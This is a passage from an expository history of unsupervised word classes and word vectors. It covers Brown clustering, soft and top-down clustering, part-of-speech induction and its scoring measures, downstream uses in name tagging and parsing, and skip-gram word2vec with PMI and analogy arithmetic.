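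The group also tried a much wider context, counting words that occurred within 500 words of each other but leaving out the closest ones. This produced classes based on topic, such as *attorney*, *counsel*, *trial*, *court* and *judge*. These differ from the classes based on adjacent words because of the window size, as in the *Hogwarts* example.

### A small gain in prediction

The classes were meant to predict words, and the usual measure of prediction is perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that remain possible at each step under a model, so lower is better. In the *cat* and *dog* text, the model with one class for articles and one for nouns has a perplexity of 2, because the next word is always one of two equally likely words. Merging only *the* with *cat* raises the perplexity to about 3.4.

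Brown and colleagues trained models to predict each word from the previous two, then tested them on the Brown corpus (named after the university), which was not in the training text. The word-based model had a perplexity of 244 and the class-based model had 271, so replacing words with classes made prediction worse. A weighted combination of the two had a perplexity of 236, 3.3% lower than the word-based model alone.

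Using classes reduced the estimated share of three-word sequences missing from the counts from 14.7% to 3.8%. But it did so by discarding differences between words that are useful whenever the counts are good. The class model also took only about a third as much storage, which mattered in 1992. The group admitted that the combined model had not improved much, but was confident that classes would eventually bring significant gains. Brown clusters later proved useful as inputs to parsers.

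### Words that belong in several classes

The restriction to one class per word causes trouble in ordinary English, where *plant* is both a noun and a verb. Pereira, Tishby and Lee, in *Distributional Clustering of English Words* (1993), removed it by giving each word a degree of membership in every class. They grouped nouns according to the verbs that take them as direct objects. Each noun n then has a distribution pₙ over verbs, each cluster c has an average distribution p_c, and the model rebuilds the noun as a mixture:

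pₙ(v) ≈ Σ P(c | n) p_c(v)

This has the same form as the dictionary that split *apple* into a fruit part and a computing part, except that the weights here must be positive and add up to 1, and nothing requires most of them to be zero.

The membership P(c | n) depends on how badly the cluster's average distribution fits the noun's. This misfit is the relative entropy, D = Σ pₙ(v) log [pₙ(v) / p_c(v)], which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Membership is proportional to e^(−βD), where β controls how much the misfit matters. Suppose a noun has a misfit of 1 with one cluster and 2 with another. If β is 0.1, its memberships are about 52% and 48%. At β = 1 they are 73% and 27%, and at β = 5 the better cluster gets more than 99%.

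The procedure starts with β close to zero and a single cluster containing everything. As β rises, the procedure alternates between recalculating the memberships and recalculating the cluster averages. At certain values of β the cluster becomes unstable and splits in two, and its parts split later. The method is called deterministic annealing, by analogy with the slow cooling of a physical system.

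Pereira and colleagues tried their clustering method on the 64 nouns that appeared most often as the object of the verb *fire* in a year of Associated Press news. The first split separated weapons from people who lose their jobs. A further split divided the weapons, less sharply, into projectiles and guns. The researchers did not give the program any information that *fire* has more than one meaning, but they had chosen a verb whose meanings are unusually distinct.

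They also had a better way than Brown clustering to choose the number of classes. For the 1,000 most common nouns in a larger sample, they measured how well the clusters fitted verb–noun pairs kept out of the training data. The fit improved up to 206 clusters and then got worse, because further clusters captured chance patterns in the training data. So 206 was a good number for prediction with that amount of text, but this does not mean that English nouns come in 206 kinds. The paper calls for a more rigorous assessment of whether the clusters are meaningful, and suggests comparing them with human judgments.

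Hinrich Schütze of Stanford used vectors instead. In *Part-of-Speech Induction from Scratch* (1993), he represented each word by counts of the words that appeared near it, then compressed these counts to 10 or 15 numbers. He used singular value decomposition, which finds the short vectors that reconstruct the original table of counts with the least squared error. He printed the nearest neighbours of 20 randomly selected words, and most were of the right grammatical kind. The neighbours of *athlete* were all singular nouns, but those of *walks* were a mix that included *floats*, *collapsed* and *disapproved*. Schütze explained that an ambiguous word's vector blends its noun and verb uses, and the blend can fall near words of an unrelated kind.

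Two years later, in *Distributional Part-of-Speech Tagging*, he therefore classified individual occurrences instead of words. He gave each word one vector for its left neighbours and another for its right neighbours, counting only the 250 commonest words of the Brown corpus. An occurrence of *work* in "her work seemed" then combines four vectors:

- the right-hand vector of *her*, for what usually follows it
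- the left-hand vector of *work*
- the right-hand vector of *work*
- the left-hand vector of *seemed*, for what usually precedes it

He compressed the combined vectors to 50 numbers each and grouped them into 200 classes. The compression also helped with words like *a* and *an*, which can never share a right-hand neighbour because *a* comes before consonants and *an* before vowels. It keeps the broad patterns in the table and drops minor ones like this difference.

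Using context raised the average agreement with human grammatical tags from 0.49 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the program still failed on rare uses. *Ties*, for example, is a verb in only two of its 15 occurrences in the corpus, and the program got both wrong. Schütze also found pairs and triples of classes that no linguist would have separated. Allowing a word to have several classes dealt with ambiguity, but the program still had too little evidence about uncommon words.

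### Dividing from the top

Merging begins with single words, many of them rare, so its earliest decisions have the weakest evidence. John McMahon and Francis Smith of Queen's University Belfast worked in the opposite direction in *Improving Statistical Language Model Performance with Automatically Generated Word Hierarchies* (1996). They divided the whole vocabulary in two, divided each half again, and continued to a depth of 16 levels. At each level, their program started from a random arrangement and repeatedly made the single move that most increased the mutual information of adjacent classes, the same quantity Brown and colleagues used.

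Dividing the vocabulary from the top down bases the early decisions on large counts, but a word placed in the wrong half can never cross over later. When the two researchers ran both methods on the 256 most common words from a set of railway enquiries, neither was clearly better. Merging kept the verbs together better but filled half of its tree with number words. Division produced a more sensible overall layout but was less accurate in the details. It also took several weeks to place just 569 words on a workstation of the time. A faster method then placed the next 15,000, and the program assigned the remaining 17,791 words, more than half of the vocabulary, at random.

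The program started from a random arrangement, so the pair could rerun it to check whether it gave the same classes. They used an artificial language of 29 words whose grammar they knew. Every run separated nouns from verbs, but the details varied. One run separated humans from small animals but did not group all the food words together. Another grouped the food words perfectly but mixed the aggressive animals with the others. Each run had stopped at a local optimum, an arrangement that no single move can improve even though a better one exists. Brown's merging method can get stuck in the same way, but rerunning it would not reveal the problem because it has no random start and gives the same classes each time.

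McMahon and Smith were less thorough about baselines. They called comparison with randomly generated classes scientifically reliable but decided against it, because they thought their classes were obviously not random and because, they argued, many procedures could produce non-random classes that have nothing to do with grammar. The second point is a good one, but it is a reason to use tougher baselines, such as classes based on word frequency alone, rather than none. Most researchers at the time simply looked at the classes and judged whether they made sense.

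The Belfast classes reduced perplexity from 621.6 to 577.4, or 7.1%, compared with IBM's 3.3%. The two percentages are not directly comparable because McMahon and Smith trained on about 600,000 words, which, as they acknowledged, made their word model much weaker and easier to improve. Their comparison of models trained on the same text is more informative. Among models that use only the preceding word, adding the best single level of classes to the words gave a perplexity of 606, and adding all the levels gave 580. No single number of classes seems to have been right for every word, since coarser classes work better where counts are scarcer.

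### Colorless green ideas

Word classes also provided an answer to Chomsky's 1957 argument against statistics. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Presumably no one had ever said either sentence or any part of it, so he argued that any statistical model would reject both on the same grounds, although only the first is grammatical.

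Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that this assumes a model must give zero probability to unseen events. Models based on raw counts do, but statisticians already had ways to reserve some probability for such events, including one published in 1953. Word classes do this too. If many adjectives precede nouns in the training text, a class-based model can give *green ideas* a reasonable probability even if the pair never occurs there.

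The model that Pereira used comes from Saul and Pereira, in *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing* (1997). It is a soft version of the class bigram model:

P(w₂ | w₁) = Σ P(w₂ | c) P(c | w₁)

The preceding word belongs to each class with some probability, and each class predicts the next word directly. The classes are latent, meaning they do not appear in the data. Training starts with provisional probabilities and uses them to estimate, for each pair of adjacent words in the text, how likely each class is to have linked the two. It then recalculates the probabilities, using these estimates as fractional counts, and repeats. Each round makes the training text more probable until the probabilities converge, though again possibly at a local optimum.

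With 32 classes, many of the 300 most common words were spread widely across classes, so assigning each word to only one would have lost information. The model also gave a nonzero probability to every word pair in 13 million words of new text.

Pereira trained a version with 16 classes on newspaper text and used it to calculate the probabilities of Chomsky's two sentences. The grammatical one was about 200,000 times more probable. This refutes the claim that no statistical model can distinguish the sentences, since even a very simple one does. Pereira thought such work might begin a new version of Harris's programme, in which grammatical ideas limit the range of models and statistics are used to fit them to data. The clustering papers of 1992 and 1993 had not made this connection to Harris explicit.

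A single pair of sentences is a narrow test, however. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, accepted that Chomsky's argument fails for the original pair, and found that a model based on three-word sequences also gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, by a factor of about 38. They then asked people which order was more acceptable in every pair drawn from the 120 possible orders of the five words. The three-word model's probabilities accounted for only 10% of the variation in people's ratings, and those from a small neural network for 20%. They did not test Pereira's class model, and both of their models were far weaker than current language models. But their results show that it is much easier to separate one good sentence from its reversal than to match human judgments of all the orders.

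## How to score classes nobody labelled, 1994 to 2010

The IBM group's tables let readers judge word classes by eye, but reading lists of words is a poor way to compare two methods. Researchers therefore settled on a shared test, part-of-speech induction. A program sorts the words of a plain text into clusters, and researchers measure how closely the clusters match the parts of speech that people have marked in the same text. The usual gold standard was the Wall Street Journal section of the Penn Treebank, which has about 1.17 million tokens and 45 different tags. These tags are finer than the parts of speech taught in school, with separate tags for singular and plural nouns, for instance.

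Supervised programs, which learn from tagged text, already got more than 97% of these tags right, so nobody needed induction for English newspapers. Induction was more attractive for languages with no tagged text. Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman wrote *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction* (2010) with more than 50 such languages in mind, some of them dead.

### More probable text, worse tags

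Many of the newer programs used a hidden Markov model. In this model every token has an unseen state, which depends on the state before it, and each word depends only on its own state:

P(words and states) = the product, over all positions i, of P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁) × P(wᵢ | sᵢ)

A hidden Markov model is the class bigram model of 1992 without the rule that a word always belongs to the same class, so *plant* can have one state in "a plant" and another in "to plant". Training proceeds in rounds, much as it did for Saul and Pereira's soft classes. Each round makes the training text more probable under the model, and researchers hoped it would also make the states more like parts of speech.

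Merialdo (1994), in *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, tested this hope on about a million words of Associated Press news, using 76 tags and a dictionary of the tags each word could have. The dictionary tied each state to a named tag, so scoring was simply a matter of counting errors. One model started with nothing but the dictionary, and the others started with counts from hand-tagged sentences. Each then had ten rounds of training on untagged text. The table gives the percentage of correct tags in 2,000 separate sentences:

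| Hand-tagged sentences at the start | Before training | Best round | After ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77.0 | 86.6 (tenth) | 86.6 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 93.1 (third) | 92.6 |
| 2,000 | 95.4 | 95.8 (first) | 94.4 |
| 40,186 | 97.0 | none better | 95.2 |

The 77.0% in the top row comes from choosing tags at random. It is so high because almost half the words in the text had only one possible tag in the dictionary. Ten rounds of training raised accuracy considerably, but a model built from 100 hand-tagged sentences was more accurate without any further training. When the starting model was good, training made it less accurate, even though every round made the text more probable under the model.

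*Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?* reached much the same conclusion about this training procedure, for which Baum-Welch is the standard name. It describes three typical patterns, and in two of them training eventually lowers accuracy. The quality of the starting model and the similarity between the tagged text and the new text predict which pattern will occur.

Merialdo advised checking the tags against held-out tagged text after every round and stopping when they got worse. This is sensible, but it requires labels, which induction is supposed to do without.

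### Scoring clusters that have no names

Without a dictionary, the program's output is only a set of numbered clusters. If *dog* is in cluster 17, we don't know whether to count cluster 17 as the nouns. Researchers have to match clusters to tags before they can count errors, or find a score that needs no matching.

Suppose a text has eight tokens. *Dog*, *fox*, *wolf* and *tree* are nouns, while *eat*, *know*, *sing* and *go* are verbs. A program produces two clusters:

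- dog, fox, wolf, eat
- know, sing, go, tree

*Many-to-one accuracy* is the share of tokens that have the most common tag in their cluster. Here that is six of the eight tokens, or 75%. Several clusters can have the same most common tag, so a program that put each token in its own cluster would score 100% without having learned anything.

*One-to-one accuracy*, which Haghighi and Klein proposed in 2006, assigns each tag to at most one cluster. The two clusters above still score 75%, but eight clusters of one token each score only 25%, because only two of them are assigned a tag. The drawback is that every token in a leftover cluster counts as wrong, however sensible the cluster is. A program that separated animals from plants would lose credit for one of the two groups, since both are nouns.

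Neither kind of accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed. If three classes of five items are grouped into three clusters of five, each with three items from a different class, both accuracies are 60%, whichever classes the other two items in each cluster come from. But a cluster is more orderly if those two items come from the same class than from two different ones. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, used a similar example to argue for entropy-based scores, which reflect this difference.

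The entropy H(T) is our uncertainty about the tag of a randomly chosen token. With equal numbers of nouns and verbs, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T | C) is the uncertainty that remains when we know the token's cluster. For a cluster with three tokens of one kind and one of the other, this is

−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.81 bits

so knowing the cluster removes only 0.19 bits. H(C | T) is the reverse, the uncertainty about a token's cluster when we know its tag.

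*Variation of information*, which Marina Meilă introduced for comparing clusterings, adds the two conditional entropies:

VI = H(T | C) + H(C | T)

A perfect match scores 0, and higher scores are worse. The *V-measure* of Rosenberg and Hirschberg instead converts each conditional entropy to a fraction and combines the results:

- homogeneity: h = 1 − H(T | C) / H(T)
- completeness: c = 1 − H(C | T) / H(C)
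- V = 2hc / (h + c)

Homogeneity (h) is 1 when no cluster mixes tags, and completeness (c) is 1 when no tag is spread over several clusters. V is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low. In the example, h and c are both 0.19, so V is also 0.19. If each of the eight tokens has its own cluster, h is 1. The uncertainty about a token's cluster is then 3 bits, and knowing its tag still leaves 2, so c is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and V is 0.5.

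| | Many-to-one | One-to-one | VI (lower is better) | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two clusters above | 75% | 75% | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Eight clusters of one token | 100% | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| One cluster of eight tokens | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

Only one-to-one accuracy ranks the two flawed clusters above both of the useless arrangements. Eight clusters score best on many-to-one accuracy and V, and a single cluster scores best on variation of information.

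Such a small text exaggerates the problem, but it persists in large ones. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues scored similar arrangements of the Wall Street Journal text. Giving every token its own cluster produced a many-to-one accuracy of 100% and a V of 0.35. Putting everything in one cluster gave 14% and 0, and a random division into 45 clusters gave almost exactly the same scores. A V of 0.35 is therefore not impressive in itself, at least for a method that can create any number of clusters.

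### Why more probable text need not mean better tags

Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, trained hidden Markov models on the Wall Street Journal text without a dictionary. (EM is expectation-maximization, the training procedure Merialdo used.) With 50 states, the models averaged 62% accuracy under many-to-one scoring and 40% under one-to-one.

Johnson explained the gap by counting how many tokens each state received. Parts of speech vary greatly in size, and six of the tags cover more than 55% of the text. The trained models spread the tokens much more evenly, so several states had to share each common tag. Linguists don't divide up a language this way, but it is probably a reasonable way to predict words, since splitting a very large class such as singular nouns helps with far more tokens than reserving a state for a rare tag.

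If that explanation is right, a model with fewer states should match the tags better one-to-one. Johnson tried 25 states, too few to give each tag its own. One-to-one accuracy rose to 46%, while many-to-one fell to 56%. Adding a Bayesian prior, here a built-in preference for states with few different words, had a similar effect. The best version scored 47% one-to-one and 50% many-to-one. Whether these changes were improvements depends on the measure.

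The variation of information was 4.46 bits for the 50-state models and 4.23 for the 25-state ones. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues later got 4.33 by putting the whole corpus in one cluster. By this measure, the 50-state models did slightly worse than a single cluster, and the 25-state models only slightly better. The models did find some grammatical structure, which few readers would have guessed from the scores alone, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the measure than against the models.

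Johnson also found that training took longer than people had thought. Accuracy often fell in the early rounds, as it had for Merialdo's better models, but after about 100 rounds it began to rise again and kept improving. Some earlier failures may therefore have come from stopping too soon. Johnson ran each model for 1,000 rounds, which took about two and a half days.

Scores also depended on the random start. Ten runs of the same 50-state model gave one-to-one accuracies between 38% and 45%, a spread as large as the gain from the best Bayesian prior. Johnson therefore reported averages and standard deviations. He also pointed out that Haghighi and Klein's 41.3% for a more elaborate model was hard to compare with 40% because they had given no measure of variation.

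### Seven systems on the same text

By 2010 there were many induction systems, but most papers compared a new one with only one or two others and used different measures. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues ran seven of them on the same data, with their default settings:

- Brown clustering, from 1992.
- Alexander Clark's method, from 2003, which is similar but also favours putting words with similar spellings together.
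- Chris Biemann's method, from 2006, which links words with similar contexts in a network and looks for dense regions.
- Two Bayesian hidden Markov models from 2007, one by Goldwater and Griffiths and the other by Johnson.
- A 2009 model by Graça and colleagues, which directly limits how many tags a word tends to have.
- A 2010 model by Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, which takes account of capital letters and three-letter sequences.

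Biemann's system chooses its own number of clusters and produced 568, so its accuracies are not comparable with the others, and its V was middling. The remaining six each made 45 clusters:

| | Run time | Many-to-one | One-to-one | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown | 10 minutes | 67.8% | 50.1% | 0.63 |
| Clark | 40 minutes | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.66 |
| Goldwater and Griffiths | 4 hours | 63.2% | 41.5% | 0.56 |
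| Johnson | 10 hours | 50.2% | 46.5% | 0.49 |
| Graça | 10 hours, 16 processor cores | 62.4% | 43.2% | 0.55 |
| Berg-Kirkpatrick | 40 hours, 16 processor cores | 73.9% | 53.3% | 0.68 |

Brown clustering, then 18 years old, beat three of the four newer hidden Markov models on every measure. Only the newest system matched Clark's, and it took about 60 times as long on 16 times as many cores. These were the two best systems and the only ones that used spelling. Clark's method otherwise closely resembles Brown clustering, so spelling probably accounts for most of its lead.

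The seven systems show that newer was not generally better, but they do not show why. *SVD and Clustering for Unsupervised POS Tagging* (Lamar, Maron and colleagues, 2010) suggests one reason. Lamar and colleagues took a set of Johnson-style models that could give the same word different tags in different sentences, and changed every occurrence of a word to the tag the model had given it most often. Many-to-one accuracy with the 45 tags rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points, so allowing a word's tag to vary had slightly lowered accuracy overall. Lamar and colleagues also revised Schütze's 1995 method to give each word one tag, and it matched recent hidden Markov models in a few minutes of computing.

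Many English words can be more than one part of speech. Dubbin and Blunsom (2014), in *Modelling the Lexicon in Unsupervised Part of Speech Induction*, later let their model learn which combinations of tags a word may have. It reached 77.5% many-to-one accuracy, the same as the best model that allowed only one tag per word, and trained in half the time.

The number of clusters can matter as much as the choice of system. When Christodoulopoulos and colleagues increased the number of Brown clusters from 45 to 200, many-to-one accuracy rose to almost 85%, higher than any system in the table. An obvious safeguard is to name the clusters on one half of the text and count errors on the other. This reduces the score for single-token clusters from 100% to 0%, but it makes hardly any difference for up to 200 clusters. One-to-one accuracy and variation of information were best at 25 to 30 clusters,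 not 45. V changed least with the number of clusters, so the group recommended it for comparing systems that use different numbers. Dubbin and Blunsom pointed out that this advantage disappears when the number of clusters is fixed, and went back to many-to-one accuracy.

The group then tried the systems on George Orwell's novel *1984* in English and seven other languages, including Czech, Estonian and Hungarian. All the systems did best on English, often by a wide margin. Clark's system was clearly the best overall, but its V was 0.61 for English and only 0.46 for Estonian. The two systems that used spelling had no special advantage in languages with complicated word endings, where we might expect spelling to help most. A method developed on English newspapers may therefore be much less useful for the languages where it is needed.

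In their last test, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues examined the most typical words of each cluster, its prototypes. Haghighi and Klein had built a tagger that starts from a few example words for each part of speech, and it got about 80% of the tags right when the examples came from human-tagged text. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues instead gave it up to ten words from each induced cluster, choosing common words that were similar to the rest of their cluster and unlike the words in other clusters.

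The tagger did best with prototypes from Brown clustering, scoring 76.1% many-to-one and a V of 0.69, higher than any of the original systems. Prototypes from the Berg-Kirkpatrick system produced worse tags than the system had on its own. Perhaps the errors in the Brown clusters were mostly among the less central words, so that picking a few central ones discarded many of the mistakes. On *1984*, however, prototypes helped the Brown clusters only a little and made Clark's results worse in every language.

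### Are the human tags right?

All these scores use the 45 tags as the right answer. A cluster containing only the days of the week, one of the best in the 1992 tables, therefore lowers completeness, because the Penn Treebank gives weekdays the same tag as other proper nouns. The group found a similar problem when they merged the tags into 13 broader ones. Scores fell, partly because the systems had separated different kinds of punctuation and the broader tags no longer did.

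In 2009, Stella Frank, Sharon Goldwater and Frank Keller proposed a score that uses no human tags. Their method collects frames of two words with a gap between them, such as "the __ ball". If *blue* and *red* both fill that gap somewhere in the corpus, they belong to the same substitutable set. Precision is the share of pairs within clusters that also share a frame, recall is the share of pairs within frames that also share a cluster, and the score is their harmonic mean. This is essentially Harris's substitution test with a corpus in place of the native speaker.

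The substitutability score gives 0 both to a single cluster and to clusters of one token, so neither can be used to inflate the score. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues found that the Brown clusters also scored higher than the output of a supervised tagger, which scored only 7.5% even though it agreed with the human tags 98% of the time. They suggest that the human tags reflect only grammar, while substitution also depends on meaning. *Red* fits "the __ ball" much better than *parliamentary* does, though both are adjectives.

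This supports the view that the tags are only one reasonable way to classify words. It does not show that Brown clusters are better, because the clustering method and the score both rely on neighbouring words, so the method is likely to score well. The scores are also hard to interpret, since none the group observed reached 20%.

### Clusters as inputs to other programs

Another way to avoid the argument about tags is to test the clusters on a downstream task, a practical job that uses them as one of its inputs. Miller, Guinness and Zamanian used Brown clusters in *Name Tagging with Word Clusters and Discriminative Training* (2004) to find the names of people, organizations and places in news text, along with dates and sums of money. A potential customer had told them that their existing system took too long to set up. The system needed about 150,000 words of labelled examples, which would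 take one person nearly four days to label.

The tree of mergers made it unnecessary to choose a number of clusters. Each word has a path from the top of the tree, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Words that share the first eight digits belong to the same broad group, and words that share the first 20 belong to a much narrower one. Miller and colleagues gave their program groups of four different sizes and let it learn from the labelled examples which to use. Even if *AT&T* never appears in those examples, the program may recognise it as a company name because many company names that do appear are in the same cluster.

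They measured success with the F-score, which combines the proportion of the program's names that are correct with the proportion of real names it finds. With a million labelled words, the new program with clusters scored 96.08 and the older system 94.72, which means about a quarter fewer errors. The new program needed only 50,000 labelled words to pass 90, while the older system needed 150,000. Without clusters, the new program was no better than the older system, so these gains came from the clusters. When the program with clusters also chose which sentences a person should label next, it needed fewer than 20,000 labelled words to pass 90.

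Koo, Carreras and Collins (2008), in *Simple Semi-supervised Dependency Parsing*, tested the clusters in a dependency parser, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "Ms. Haag plays Elianti", for example, *Haag* and *Elianti* both depend on *plays*. Adding clusters raised the share of correct links from 92.02% to 93.16% in English, which removed about 14% of the errors, and from 86.13% to 87.13% in Czech. Clusters also roughly halved the labelled text the parser needed to reach a given accuracy.

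They also ran the parser without part-of-speech tags. Its accuracy on their development data fell from 92.42% to 86.73%, and adding clusters raised it to 91.84%. The clusters recovered about nine-tenths of what the tags had contributed, although Brown clusters agree with human tags only moderately well. One reason is that the parser used up to 1,000 clusters instead of 45, and learned from labelled sentences how to use them. Stratos and Collins write in *Simple semi-supervised POS tagging* that using Brown clusters in place of part-of-speech tags became standard practice.

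The best cluster size depended on the task. For parsing, Koo and colleagues used the first four to six digits of a word's path as a substitute for its part of speech, and the whole path as a substitute for the word. The 12- to 20-digit groups that had helped with names worked badly. Koo and colleagues suggest that finding names requires fine distinctions, such as between *Alice* and *Intel*, while grammar depends more on broad ones, such as between *apple* and *eat*. If so, the number of word classes in English depends on what the classes are for.

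In *Word representations*, Turian, Ratinov and Bengio (2010) compared Brown clusters with two early kinds of word vector. They built all three from the same 37 million words of cleaned Reuters news and added them to strong supervised programs for finding names and for dividing sentences into short phrases. All three improved both programs, and combining clusters with vectors improved them further. Turian and colleagues had previously reported that one kind of vector did not help, but they withdrew that result after improving how they trained the vectors.

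## Word vectors and analogy arithmetic, 2003 to 2016

Word classes treat two words as either in the same class or not. Brown clustering adds some gradation by producing a tree with both coarse and fine groups, but each word still has only one place in the tree. Words can resemble each other in several ways at once. *Walked* is like *walking* because both refer to walking, and like *swam* because both are past tenses. If each word is represented by a vector of several hundred numbers, *walked* can be close to *walking* in some respects and to *swam* in others, to varying degrees.

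Latent semantic analysis, which dates from around 1990, already represented words as vectors. It counted how often each word appeared in each document, then shortened the rows of the resulting table by singular value decomposition, which Schütze also used. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that learned word vectors while learning to predict the next word. It looked up a vector for each of the preceding words, passed these through a layer of hidden units, and assigned a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Training adjusted the vectors along with the network's weights.

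The network was slow to train. With ten preceding words, vectors of 100 numbers, 500 hidden units and a vocabulary of 100,000, it needs about 500,000 multiplications to compute the hidden layer and another 50 million to compute the output, for every token of the training text. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) removed the hidden layer and used a faster way to compute the output, which let them train on billions of words at Google. They cite Bengio and neural network research from the 1980s, but not Harris, Firth or Brown clustering.

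### Telling real pairs from random ones

The more influential of their two models, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Every word has two vectors, w for when it is in the middle and c for when it is part of the context. The model's probability that context word c appears near word w is

P(c | w) = e^(w·c) / Σ e^(w·c′)

Training looks for the vectors that give the highest average log probability to the neighbours that actually occur. The difficulty is the sum below the line, which runs over every word c′ in the vocabulary. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, avoided it by giving the model an easier task, which is to tell real neighbours from random words. This is negative sampling, and the software that implements it is word2vec. It works as follows:

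1. Give every word two vectors with arbitrary starting values.
2. Go through the text. At each word, choose a window size at random, up to some maximum, and pair the word with each neighbour in the window.
3. For each real pair, draw k random words as false neighbours.
4. Adjust the vectors slightly to increase the score of the real pair and reduce the scores of the false ones.
5. At the end, keep the word vectors. Most users discard the context vectors.

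For one real pair, the quantity to increase is

log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·c₁) + … + log σ(−w·c_k)

where c₁ to c_k are the false neighbours. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that a pair is real. Each adjustment moves w a little towards the context vectors of its real neighbours and away from those of the false ones. *Cherry* and *strawberry* both move towards *pie*, and so towards each other, although the program never compares them directly.

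Two adjustments for word frequency made a large difference. The program draws false neighbours in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often. It also skips each occurrence of a word whose frequency is f with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is typically 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. This skipping cut training time by more than half and improved the vectors of rare words. Mikolov and colleagues chose both formulas because they worked, without deriving them from theory.

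### The statistic behind the vectors

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the training aims at. Suppose a word and a context word occur together n times as a real pair and m times as a false one. Writing x for w·c, the part of the objective that depends on this pair is

n log σ(x) + m log σ(−x)

It is greatest when n σ(−x) = m σ(x), which simplifies to eˣ = n/m. If the program draws k false neighbours for each real one, according to plain word frequency, then m is k times the number of meetings we would expect by chance. Therefore

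w·c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, which is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance predicts and negative if they do so less often. For example, if a pair occurs 60 times where chance predicts 10, its PMI is log 6, or 1.79. With k = 5 there are about 50 false pairs, and the dot product should be log(60/50), or 0.18, which is 1.79 minus log 5.

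Brown clustering also relies on PMI. It tries to preserve average mutual information, which is the PMI of adjacent classes averaged over the text. In the small text about cats and dogs, *the cat* was twice as common as chance predicts, so its PMI was one bit. Skip-gram uses a wider window and fits the PMI of individual word pairs, but both methods use how much more or less often words occur together than chance predicts. Levy and Goldberg also presented skip-gram as an application of Harris's distributional hypothesis, a connection missing from the first skip-gram paper.

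Real word vectors only approximate the formula, which holds exactly only if each dot product can take its best value independently of the others. That would need far more dimensions than anyone uses. On Wikipedia, with k = 1, vectors with 100 dimensions missed the best possible value of the objective by 31%, and vectors with 1,000 dimensions missed it by 7%. When the vectors can't fit every pair, errors on frequent pairs lower the objective more, so training fits those pairs more closely. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, so researchers who work with the table directly often replace all its negative values with zero, which gives positive PMI.

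The formula also relates words to contexts, but people mostly use the vectors to compare words with each other. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that skip-gram gives similar words similar vectors, although in practice it does.

### King minus man plus woman

Researchers had usually judged word vectors by looking at each word's nearest neighbours. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig introduced a harder test with 8,000 grammar questions such as "*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to what?" A program answers "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing b − a + c from the words' vectors and picking the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result.

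These invented figures give the number of times more often than chance that four words occur near three others:

| | he | throne | gown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| king | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| queen | 1 | 32 | 8 |

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the PMI in bits, so *man* becomes (2, 0, 0), *woman* (0, 0, 1), *king* (2, 5, 2) and *queen* (0, 5, 3). Then

king − man + woman = (2 − 2 + 0, 5 − 0 + 0, 2 − 0 + 1) = (0, 5, 3)

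which is exactly *queen*. If *princess* were (0, 2, 3), its cosine with the result would be only 0.90. With real vectors the result never lands exactly on a word, so the program has to take the nearest. Nor do real vectors have columns called *he* or *throne*. Rotating the whole space would change every number but none of the cosines, so the method depends on the difference between *man* and *woman* and not on any particular column.

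For their first skip-gram paper, Mikolov and colleagues built a larger test, now usually called the Google set. It has 8,869 semantic questions, on subjects such as capitals, currencies and family members, and 10,675 syntactic ones. Many of the questions come from a few lists. For example, 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500. These are the percentages of correct answers for four models, each with vectors of 640 numbers and the same training text of 320 million words:

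| | Semantic | Syntactic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 |
| Feedforward network, like Bengio's | 23 | 53 |
| Continuous bag of words | 24 | 64 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 |

The other new model, the continuous bag of words, predicts the middle word from its neighbours. Trained on six billion words of news with vectors of 1,000 numbers, skip-gram answered 65.6% of all the analogy questions correctly. Only the exact word expected counted as correct, so synonyms were marked wrong, and random guessing from such a large vocabulary would score almost nothing. The search excluded the three words in the question, and later re-tests found that this mattered a great deal.

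The same paper tested the word vectors that Turian and colleagues had published in 2010, with only about 2% of the analogy questions answered correctly. The small training text may explain much of the low score. But such vectors had improved programs that find names in text, which suggests that vectors can be useful even if they do poorly on analogies.

Wrong answers from the better vectors were often reasonable. Given that *Japan* goes with *sushi*, the program matched *Germany* with *bratwurst* but *France* with *tapas*. It completed "*copper* is to *Cu* as *uranium* is to" with *plutonium* instead of *U*.

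Vector addition also worked. For example, *Russian* plus *river* came close to *Volga River*, which the program treated as a single word. Mikolov and colleagues explained that the vectors behave like logarithms of probabilities, so adding two vectors is like multiplying the probabilities of their contexts. The sum is therefore close to words that fit both contexts.

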